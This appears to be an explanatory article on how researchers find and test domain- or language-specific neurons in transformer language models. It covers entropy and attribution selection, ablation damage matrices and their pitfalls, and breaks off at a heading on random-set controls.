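# Testing whether neurons are specific to a domain with ablation and token analysis

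## What a domain neuron is and how candidates are chosen

A domain neuron is a unit inside a language model that researchers associate with one category of text or task, such as medicine, Chinese or computer code. Researchers usually choose candidates by running a model on several collections of text and finding which neurons are far more active on one collection than on the rest. That difference in activity doesn't show whether the neurons do anything particular for the domain, which researchers commonly test in two ways. Ablation means switching the neurons off and measuring which domains the model gets worse at. Token analysis means finding out which words activate the neurons and which predictions the neurons change. Both tests need a list of candidate neurons, and different ways of choosing candidates can produce quite different lists.

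### Tokens, feed-forward blocks and neurons

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, part of a rarer word, a comma, or an indent in a program. The model converts each token to a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine its probabilities for the next token.

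Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block, also called the MLP or FFN, processes each position separately. The feed-forward block expands the incoming vector into a longer hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or about 352,000 in all. The 70-billion-parameter version has 2.29 million.

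In older models a neuron had a single vector of input weights. Llama, OLMo, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated form, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe one neuron at a time. Each neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and one output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$. If $x$ is the normalised residual-stream vector that enters the block, the activation of neuron $i$ is

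$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x)$$

Swish (also known as SiLU) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. Gemma has a close relative, GeLU, in its place. So the gate product roughly settles whether the neuron is on, and the other product scales the result and can flip its sign. The block then adds up all its neurons:

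$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

A neuron's contribution at a given position is its activation times its output vector. Training fixes the direction of that vector, and the input only affects how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts. Gerstner and Schütze point out that activations in gated models can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can push the predictions one way in one context and the opposite way in another.

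A large activation also does not guarantee a large effect. A neuron with activation 5 and an output vector of length 0.1 contributes less than one with activation 1 and an output vector of length 1. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, account for this when they measure a neuron's importance. Their models have many small feed-forward blocks per layer ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so a neuron's contribution is also multiplied by a routing weight. They square the product of routing weight and activation, sum over all tokens in a domain's text, take the square root, and multiply by the length of the output vector.

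*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying single neurons, even though a concept could lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of them, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest set of neurons found to account for how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects was about 100 times smaller than the equivalent set of coordinates from the block's output. With a better scoring method, some 200 neurons were nearly enough. These results don't imply that each neuron has one meaning, since many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

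### A domain is a dataset

Nobody hands a model "biology" as such. An experimenter picks a dataset, and the dataset is the domain for the purposes of the experiment.

For natural languages, choosing text to represent the domain looks easy. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used a large multilingual corpus, mostly web text, for 21 languages. One can treat programming languages the same way. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, compared GitHub code in 11 programming languages and text from English Wikipedia, using up to 50,000 files or articles for each.

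When the domains are school subjects, the questions usually come from exam-style benchmarks. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, used questions from six high-school subjects, including physics and geography, with 100 questions for most subjects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses broader domains (language, formal reasoning, physics and social reasoning), each made up of a group of tasks. For models that accept images as well as text, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, used five visual question-answering datasets to represent everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving and remote sensing.

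A dataset has properties besides its domain label, and a neuron may respond to those instead. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compares English, Spanish, Chinese and code, where "code" is a benchmark of short Python exercises and "English" is Wikipedia articles. A neuron that prefers this code to this English may be responding to code in general, to Python or to exercises. Format can also affect which neurons are chosen. Zhou and colleagues picked the most important neurons separately for multiple-choice questions and for free-form generation within the same content or language category. On average, the two formats shared only 35% of their neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% (generation) or 67% (multiple choice). Armstrong and colleagues also found an effect of format in a pilot experiment, where the model's representations of exam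 questions clustered by the answer letter it was about to give, so they dropped the answer options and kept only the question text.

### Selection by activation entropy

The best-known selection method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), from Tang and colleagues. It picks neurons that are often active in one or two languages and seldom in the others.

Take one neuron and run the model over the text of language $k$. The activation probability $p_k$ is the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is active, and "active" here means that the gate value, $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)$, is above zero. Repeat for all $K$ languages. The resulting numbers do not add up to one, so divide each by their sum:

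$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j}$$

Then compute the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p'_k \log p'_k$$

Suppose a neuron has activation probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02 in three languages. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives 0.882, 0.059 and 0.059. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.110 + 0.167 + 0.167, or about 0.44. A neuron with three equal probabilities, whatever their size, normalises to one third each and has the maximum entropy, log 3, or about 1.10. Low entropy means that a neuron activates mainly in a few languages, and Tang and colleagues keep the neurons in the lowest 1%.

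Normalisation discards the neuron's absolute level of activity. Probabilities of 0.0003, 0.00002 and 0.00002 also give an entropy of 0.44, though that neuron is practically always off. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same method, notes that inactive neurons can reach low entropy trivially. The method therefore adds an activation threshold. Tang and colleagues pool the activation probabilities of all neurons in all languages and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, which is 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. A neuron qualifies if its activation probability exceeds the threshold in at least one language, and it is assigned to every language in which it does.

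The neuron in the example fails that standard because its highest activation probability, 0.30, is below 0.515, even though it is fifteen times as likely to be active in that language as in either of the others. A neuron with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.06 has exactly the same entropy and is selected. The method selects neurons that are active for most of a language's tokens, so it excludes a neuron that responds only to, say, a particular Spanish verb ending, even if that ending occurs only in Spanish.

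The procedure can also assign a neuron to more than one language. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 it returned about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for the seven languages add up to more than 34,000 because many neurons are on more than one list. Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons common to Swedish and Danish in Llama 3.1 8B, roughly three quarters of each language's total, so a neuron called "Swedish-specific" in this literature can be specific to Scandinavian languages rather than to Swedish alone.

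Huo and colleagues adapted the method from languages to domains and called it domain activation probability entropy (DAPE). They follow the same steps, using a dataset of images and questions in place of each language, and again keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the language-model part of LLaVA-NeXT, one of their two models, the number of neurons selected ranged from 423 for documents to 2,120 for remote sensing. Their printed entropy formula mistakenly uses the raw probabilities instead of the normalised ones, and implementing it as printed would favour neurons that are almost never active.

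### Selection by estimated contribution

Entropy methods record when a neuron is on but not how it affects the output, which attribution methods try to estimate. Chen and colleagues raise a neuron's value in small steps from zero to its actual level, compute how sensitive the probability of the correct answer is to it at each step, average these sensitivities, and multiply by the actual value. They then lower the scores of neurons that score highly on many unrelated questions and remove "common neurons", which promote things like option letters or the word "and". When they boosted the remaining neurons in Llama-2-7B, the probability of the right answer moved 4.4 times as much on the intended school-subject questions as on unrelated ones; for neurons picked only for high activation, the ratio was 1.0. The method that Arora and colleagues favour takes less computation, with one backward pass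 through the network per example instead of the ten they used for the older stepwise method. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, propagate relevance back from the output and choose neurons whose relevance scores in a language are unusually peaked or heavy-tailed. All of these scores are approximations, and Le and Li say they use theirs only to pick candidates, which ablation must then confirm.

### How much the thresholds decide

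Kargaran and colleagues call LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". With the standard 95th percentile, the activation threshold was 0.531 in one of their models and 0.554 in the other. The default settings gave very uneven numbers of neurons per programming language, so the researchers instead selected an equal number for each, starting at about 400 and increasing from there. They still struggled to find neurons whose removal mainly hurt C# or Java, and in CodeLlama they struggled with nearly every language except English.

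The 1% cut is a convention too. Gurgurov and colleagues try cuts from 1% to 5%, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* uses 5%. So one paper can classify a neuron as language-specific and another can leave it out, even if they agree on how it behaves. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) notes that LAPE is also sensitive to how "active" is defined. LAPE counts a gate value barely above zero the same as a very large one, and it does not use the other factor in the activation, $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$.

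The choice of comparison languages also affects which neurons are selected, though papers rarely treat it as a setting. If the earlier neuron's activation probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02 are for Spanish, English and Chinese, adding Portuguese at 0.28 raises its entropy from 0.44 to 0.93. The same neuron is then a much weaker candidate. Something similar may happen with English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the large Llama-2, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and they guess that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer neurons of its own. The neurons serving English may also be active in the other languages, which would make their entropy too high for the method to select them.

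A more basic weakness of a percentile cut is that it selects neurons even in a model with no specialised ones. Armstrong and colleagues report an absolute measure as well as a relative one. They compute each neuron's domain share, which is the mean size of its activation on one domain divided by the sum of those means over all domains. With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 25% in each. For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% in some domain, depending on the model. For four groups of school subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had a share above 60%, and 99% had a top share of at most about 39%. Yet the ranking rule that Armstrong and colleagues use for ablation, which takes the top 2% for each domain, still selects about 5,000 "biomedical" neurons in the smallest model.

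The list of selected neurons depends partly on which documents are sampled. Zhou and colleagues split each domain's 128 documents into halves and used their contribution score to select neurons from each half in six models. At a 1% cut, the selections from the two halves overlapped by 51–68%, depending on the model, while selections from different domains overlapped by 8–13%. Random selection would give about 1%. At a 6.25% cut, the figures were 58–74% and 15–24%. The signal is real and held at every cut they tried. But at the 1% cut, changing the text changed between a third and a half of the selected neurons, and loosening the cut let in more neurons that other domains share. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports much lower overlaps, 9–14% within a domain and 1–5% across domains. Each of its domains combines different tasks, which probably explains much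 of the gap.

### Selectivity, necessity and specificity

"These are the model's Chinese neurons" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

- **Selectivity:** the neurons respond mostly to Chinese.
- **Necessity:** the model's performance on Chinese depends on the neurons.
- **Specificity:** removing the neurons harms Chinese much more than it harms anything else.

Activation statistics, such as entropy and domain share, measure only a neuron's selectivity. One part of token analysis makes the selectivity claim more precise by showing what the neuron responds to within the domain, which might be the subject matter or a few words that are common there. The other part identifies which predictions the neuron's output vector raises or lowers. This suggests how the neuron could matter to a domain, but it does not measure whether performance would suffer without it.

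For necessity one has to intervene. Write $L_d$ for the model's loss on domain $d$, a number that goes up as predictions get worse. The damage from removing a set of neurons $S$ is

$$D(S,d) = L_d(\text{with } S \text{ removed}) - L_d(\text{intact})$$

If $t$ is the target domain, necessity is the claim that $D(S,t)$ is large. Specificity is the claim that $D(S,t)$ is much larger than $D(S,c)$ for every other domain $c$, so testing it requires the same ablation plus an evaluation on all the other domains. Le and Li combine the two in one score. Its "recall" measures necessity as the drop in accuracy on the target language divided by the original accuracy. Its "precision" measures specificity as the target's drop divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language. Neurons selected by LAPE had combined scores close to zero.

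That result is plausible because a neuron can easily have one property without another. A neuron can be active only on Chinese and still be dispensable, because other neurons do the same job or because its output vector is too short to have much effect. A neuron can also be necessary for Chinese without being specific to it. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation before they select anything, on the grounds that these are active in every domain and removing them damages every domain. It would be wrong to call these Chinese neurons, since they are necessary for the other domains too.

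Selection scores neurons one at a time, but ablation experiments typically remove hundreds or thousands together, so they can show that the set is necessary without showing that any single neuron in it is. A model can also distinguish domains even when its individual neurons are only weakly selective. In the school-subject experiment where no neuron passed 60%, a simple linear classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy, so the information was present but spread over many neurons.

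An experimenter can only check specificity against the domains in the evaluation. If ablating a set of "Spanish" neurons leaves English and Chinese unaffected, much of the model's ability in an untested language such as Italian may still depend on those neurons.

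## Removing neurons and measuring the damage in each domain

An ablation test of specificity removes a candidate set of neurons and measures how much worse the model becomes at the target domain and at every other domain. Repeating this for several sets gives a damage matrix, with one row for each removed set and one column for each domain. Large damage on the diagonal, where the set and the domain match, is evidence that the set is necessary for that domain. The set is specific to the domain only if the damage in the rest of its row is also small.

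### The procedure

1. Choose one candidate set per domain on one sample of text, and leave the sets alone from then on.
2. Ablate one set. At every token position, replace the activations of its neurons with an uninformative value, most often zero (the choice of value can change the size of the damage a good deal).
3. Evaluate the ablated model on all the domains, using text that played no part in choosing the neurons.
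4. Ablate a random set with the same number of neurons, evaluate again, and subtract this loss from the loss in step 3.
5. Enter the differences in the row for that candidate set, and go on to the next set.

If $S_t$ is the candidate set for domain $t$ and $R$ is the random set, the entry for domain $d$ is

$$M_{t,d} = L_d(S_t \text{ removed}) - L_d(R \text{ removed})$$

This equals $D(S_t,d) - D(R,d)$, because the intact model's loss cancels out. An entry is negative when removing the candidate set harms that domain less than removing random neurons does.

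The evaluation needs text that was not used to select the neurons. A set chosen on a few dozen documents will include neurons that respond to names or phrases in those documents, and evaluating on the same documents would count their loss as damage to the domain. Armstrong and colleagues describe a single pool of 96 text segments per language domain and mention no split between selection and evaluation. Another precaution is to avoid text that the model saw in training, which is why Tang and colleagues evaluated on a million tokens of Wikipedia per language, all from after September 2022.

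### Nats, perplexity and accuracy

The loss is usually the average negative log-likelihood, or NLL. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the NLL for that token is $-\ln p$. A token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, one with probability 0.1 costs 2.30, and one that the model was certain of costs nothing. The average over the $T$ tokens of a domain's text is

$$L_d = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

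The loss $L_d$ is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and perplexity is $e^{L_d}$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Damage of $\Delta$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$, so 0.40 nats raises it by about 49% and 2 nats makes it more than seven times as large.

Some papers measure damage by subtracting one perplexity from another, which can mislead. An increase in loss of 0.1 nats per token raises a perplexity of 5 to about 5.5 and a perplexity of 50 to about 55. The second rise is ten times as large for the same increase in loss, so languages that the model already predicts badly look more damaged than they are. Nats are safer for testing specificity because it requires comparing damage across domains.

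For exam questions, researchers usually report the damage as a change in accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy has a floor (25% for guessing among four options), and it changes only when the ablation affects the model enough to switch its answer. It can also change for reasons that have little to do with the domain. Zhou and colleagues used medical multiple-choice questions to select neurons in one small model. When they removed those neurons, the model's accuracy on a medical benchmark rose from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. After the ablation it mostly answered "yes" or "no", which happened to be right more often.

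### A worked example

The numbers in this matrix are invented, in nats, with the random loss already subtracted.

| Set removed | Chemistry | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Biology | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Law | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Removing the chemistry set raises the loss by 0.40 nats on chemistry and by 0.25 nats on biology, the largest off-target increase. The increase on chemistry is only 1.6 times the increase on biology, so "natural science" might be a better label for these neurons. Comparing chemistry with the off-target average makes the set look more specific, because that average is (0.25 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.135 nats, about a third of the increase on chemistry.

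The ratio to the average also depends on which other domains are in the study. Adding history, sport and cookery, each with a loss of 0.02, lowers the off-target average to 0.066 and doubles the ratio to about 6, although the neurons are the same. The ratio to the largest off-target loss stays at 1.6. It would change only if an added domain had a larger loss than biology, which would be worth knowing.

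Summarizing the whole matrix with a single figure hides even more. The diagonal average here is 0.35 and the off-diagonal average is about 0.09, for a ratio of 3.8. Much of that ratio comes from the law set, whose on-target loss is 15 times its largest off-target loss. The overall ratio therefore obscures the heavy overlap between two other sets.

Le and Li's precision score divides the target loss by the sum of the target loss and the largest off-target loss. For the chemistry set, the score would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25), or 0.62. A score of 0.5 would mean that the loss in some other domain is as large as the loss in the target. Any ratio of these losses becomes unstable when off-target losses are close to zero and makes no sense when they are negative. In such cases the difference between the losses is more informative. For the chemistry set, it is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 nats.

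Each row of the matrix shows how removing one set of neurons affects different domains, while each column shows how removing different sets affects one domain. Testing whether a set is specific to a domain means comparing values within its row. In real data, comparing values within a column can sometimes lead to a different conclusion.

### A clean diagonal can hide general damage

Zhou and colleagues zeroed each domain's top 10% of neurons in six mixture-of-experts models. Removing the code neurons lowered scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in every model. Removing the mathematics neurons lowered scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, to about 1% or less. Removing the same number of random neurons never lowered a task's score by more than 15.9 points, so the domain neurons are clearly necessary for these tasks. But Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated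 model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed, and they didn't exclude neurons that several domains share. The experiment therefore can't distinguish neurons for code from neurons that the model needs for everything.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* how much difference the rest of the matrix can make. Their seven tasks were law exams from three jurisdictions, mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. In each of seven models, they ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of contribution and zeroed the top 0.5% for each task. In Qwen3-8B, removing the medical set took accuracy on medical questions from 68.2% to 0.3%, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 69.4%. The diagonal result is clear, but in both Qwen3 models removing nearly any task's set took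 accuracy on nearly every task close to zero. An accuracy of 0.3% on multiple-choice questions is also far below chance, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers, and the score reveals little about its medical knowledge.

In three other models, including Gemma-3-12B, removing each set of neurons mostly harmed that set's own task. The results from two of the three are weak evidence, because the intact models already scored so badly on some tasks that their scores could not fall much further. Before any neurons were removed, GPT-OSS-20B got 5% of the medical questions right, and Gemma-4-E4B got under 1% on physical common sense.

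Onami and colleagues then looked for neurons that were on all seven lists, and found 316 out of 5,529 in Qwen3-8B and 2,055 out of 5,570 in Llama 3.1 8B. Once they removed these shared neurons from the sets, ablating a set harmed only the task it came from in every model they studied, though scores on the three law exams tended to drop together. So the original Qwen3 sets contained task-specific neurons, along with a small number of general ones whose ablation caused most of the damage to other tasks.

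Leaving shared neurons out of the ablated set makes the set more specific, but it can also reduce the damage to the target domain. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) separates neurons that serve one language from neurons that serve several. Switching off both kinds hurt a language more than switching off only its exclusive neurons. The reduction in damage can be modest, as in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), where neurons associated with a culture but not with a language accounted for about 76% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons.

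### Tang and colleagues' language experiment

Tang and colleagues' deactivation experiment is an early template for this kind of test. They zeroed the neurons that their entropy method had assigned to each language and measured the change in perplexity for every language. In Llama-2-7B, the large increases were mainly in the language whose neurons were zeroed, and the method gave similar results in several other model families. Other ways of choosing neurons did worse. Choosing neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens gave no clear pattern, and replacing activation probability with average activation caused interference between languages. For instance, zeroing the Indonesian set harmed Spanish.

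The main exception was Chinese and Japanese. Removing either language's neurons damaged both languages, and about 25% of the neurons were in both sets. Tang and colleagues think this is probably because the two writing systems share characters. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found the same overlap in another model, along with a strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay. Averaging the damage over all the other languages would have diluted the effect between Chinese and Japanese, just as law diluted biology in the invented example. Similarly, as Tang and colleagues enlarged the French set, Spanish was the only other language that was damaged much.

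They also tested Llama-2-70B on open-ended questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. Their results include a row for random removal. Subtracting each score from the random one gives a damage matrix:

| Set removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
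| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The largest number in every column is on the diagonal, so performance in each language drops most when that language's neurons are removed. The pattern doesn't always hold across rows. Removing the Spanish set harms French more than Spanish, and removing the Vietnamese set harms French, Spanish and Indonesian more than Vietnamese. Some of this is noise, since removing random neurons moved scores by as much as 0.26 in either direction. Still, the average on the diagonal is only 2.2 times the average off it, so by this measure the language neurons look much less specific than they do in the perplexity results.

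Le and Li retested the entropy method on Llama-2-7B, measuring accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. Removing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score from 34.7% to 34.1%, and removing the Vietnamese set raised the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 38.3%. Random sets of the same size did more harm. A diagonal in perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee one in accuracy. Accuracy had little room to fall, because both starting scores are not far above the 25% that guessing would get. It's also possible that the neurons mainly help the model write a language, which perplexity tests at every token, while a multiple-choice question mostly tests whether the model can read one. That can't fully explain the result, because judged answers to open-ended Chinese questions didn't get worse either. Le and Li also used three languages, while Tang and colleagues used seven, which may have changed which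 neurons qualified.

### Languages and school subjects compared

Armstrong and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on two groups of domains in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and got very different results. The first group was English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and the second was exam questions in quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Judging by activation alone, they had found that about 1% of neurons strongly favoured a single language or code, and none strongly favoured a single exam subject. They then zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured each domain, measured the loss, and subtracted the loss caused by zeroing a random set of the same size.

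For languages and code, the average increase in loss on the diagonal was 1.82 nats in the Qwen model, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral. The largest single increase was 8.58 nats, for Chinese in Mistral, while the same ablation raised the loss on English by only 0.013. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so blind guessing would give a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4 nats per token. The ablated model was therefore close to guessing blindly on Chinese. Removing only a quarter of these neurons, the top 0.5% (2,293 neurons), produced most of the effect, an increase of 6.09 nats. The diagonal average grows with model size, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

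The average losses off the diagonal were −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006 nats. Armstrong and colleagues report ratios of 37:1 to 595:1, but ratios aren't useful when the denominators are this close to zero. The 37:1 for Llama comes from dividing by 0.060 and ignoring the minus sign, and another random draw could easily have changed it several-fold. It is more meaningful to compare the loss of two or three nats on the target language with the average loss elsewhere, which is indistinguishable from the effect of random removal.

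It is less certain whether the code set is specific to code. Armstrong and colleagues also gave the ablated models 150 GSM8K problems, which are written in ordinary English.

| Set removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
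| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points more than random removal did. With 150 problems, random removal alone moved the scores by 5 to 8 points, but the code set's effect is much larger and appears in all three models. The original matrix had no mathematics column, so the code set looked almost perfectly specific. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on code neurons. But their code sample consisted of short Python exercises, so the neurons may instead support something the exercises and the word problems share, such as handling quantities or working through a stated problem.

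In Llama, removing the English set lowered the score by another 13.3 points, and removing the Chinese set lowered it by 10.0. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to mathematical content in Llama's Chinese training text, but they only presume that such content was there.

### Is the subject matrix really flat?

Armstrong and colleagues call the damage matrices for school subjects flat, and they conclude that domains get their own neurons "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese and Spanish use mostly different tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. (Vocabulary might then be the whole explanation of the language result. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) supports a version of this view.)

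Removing a subject's neurons still hurt that subject more than others. Depending on the model, it lowered the subject's score by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points more than random removal did, while scores in other subjects fell by an average of 3.1 to 7.6 points. Armstrong and colleagues put the highest ratio between the two losses at 2.4, but that doesn't fit their own ranges. The model that lost 3.1 points in other subjects must have lost at least 12.1 in the target subject, a ratio of at least 3.9. Even 2.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of 2.2 that Tang and colleagues found for languages, based on graded answers.

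Removing the elementary-science neurons, however, damaged all four subjects, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the general English and common sense that those questions require. They describe the diagonal and off-diagonal losses in the other three rows as comparable in size. If so, much of the excess on the diagonal may come from elementary science alone, and the case for neurons specific to biomedicine or the humanities would be weak. With roughly a thousand questions across the four subjects, each entry also has a standard error of about three points.

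A bigger problem is that Armstrong and colleagues scored languages by likelihood and subjects by accuracy, so the two matrices differ in more than the kind of domain. Likelihood can get much worse, as it did for Chinese (8.58 nats), but a model that gets 60% of four-option questions right can lose only 35 points before it is guessing. Likelihood also changes with every small shift in a token's probability, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer letter is most probable. Le and Li's retest is a reason for caution about accuracy, because removing the language neurons that the entropy method selects had almost no effect on it. Armstrong and colleagues might have found clearer diagonals for subjects if they had measured likelihood on biology and physics textbooks.

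The activation statistics don't depend on how one measures the damage. They show that no neuron came close to responding to only one school subject, which is a finding about selectivity, not specificity.

### Domains of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* starts from what neurons contribute and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It covers 46 tasks in four domains: language (mainly grammar), formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters, and the smallest is more than three times the size of Mistral-7B.

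The selection method, attribution patching, uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, one prompt might start "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the other "The key on the table", which calls for "is". A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by how much a small change in its activation shifts the model's preference between the two answers. The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They ablated these neurons by replacing each one's activation with its activation on the other prompt of the pair.

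No set of neurons was tested on the task it came from. For example, a set from two-number addition counts as specific to formal reasoning only if removing it lowers accuracy on other formal tasks, such as logic puzzles, but not on grammar tasks. This is a stricter test than using new text from the same dataset. Removing a set lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains, a ratio of 10.3.

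That average is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Formal reasoning also has the largest drop, at 32.0 points within the domain compared with 3.0 elsewhere. Language neurons were the most specific, with drops of 20.4 points within the domain and 0.5 elsewhere. The corresponding drops were 16.0 and 4.1 for physical reasoning, and 7.9 and 2.0 for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the ratio to about 8. The ratios also use the average off-target loss, which can hide a large loss in a single domain.

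The ratio depends strongly on how many neurons the researchers removed, which they tested in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons removed | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% of neurons. Removing the same share here would probably give a ratio between 2.6 and 4.7, which is not far from the 2.4 or 3.9 in their supposedly flat subject matrix. The difference in how many neurons were removed may explain much of the apparent conflict.

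The selection rules also pick out different neurons. Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by how active they are on a domain's text, so a neuron that is active throughout every biology question ranks high whether or not it affects the answer. Attribution patching would give that neuron a score near zero, because its activation hardly differs between the two prompts of a pair. Attribution patching can also select a neuron that is active in all domains but determines the answer in only one, which the activation ranking would miss.

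Both experiments use accuracy for their reasoning or subject domains, so accuracy alone can't explain why one found strong diagonals. But the modular architecture study's conditions favoured large drops. It kept only problems that the intact model solved in both versions, which left accuracy plenty of room to fall, and its replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to zero instead shrank the same-domain drop for formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 6.2, though drops remained larger within domains than across them.

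The domains themselves are hard to compare. Biomedical and humanities questions both require a model to read an exam question and recall facts, while judging whether a chain sinks and choosing "man" over "men" after "this" have much less in common. What counts as specific also depends on how researchers define the domains. The modular architecture study groups code and arithmetic under formal reasoning, so if removing a set of code neurons harms arithmetic, that damage adds to the within-domain figure. Armstrong and colleagues count the same result as damage outside the target domain. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply both selection rules to the same models, remove the same number of neurons, and score school subjects by likelihood as well as accuracy.

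## Controls that separate domain damage from general damage

A lower score on the target domain after ablation suggests that the model needs the ablated neurons for that domain, but it doesn't show that they are specific to it, because general damage and flaws in the test can also lower the score. The set of neurons may be large enough to cause general damage, or it may include a few neurons that every input relies on. The neurons may process the format of the test rather than its content. Ablation may also have changed which answer the model tends to give regardless of the question. With a few hundred questions, chance can move a score by several points.

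### Matched random sets

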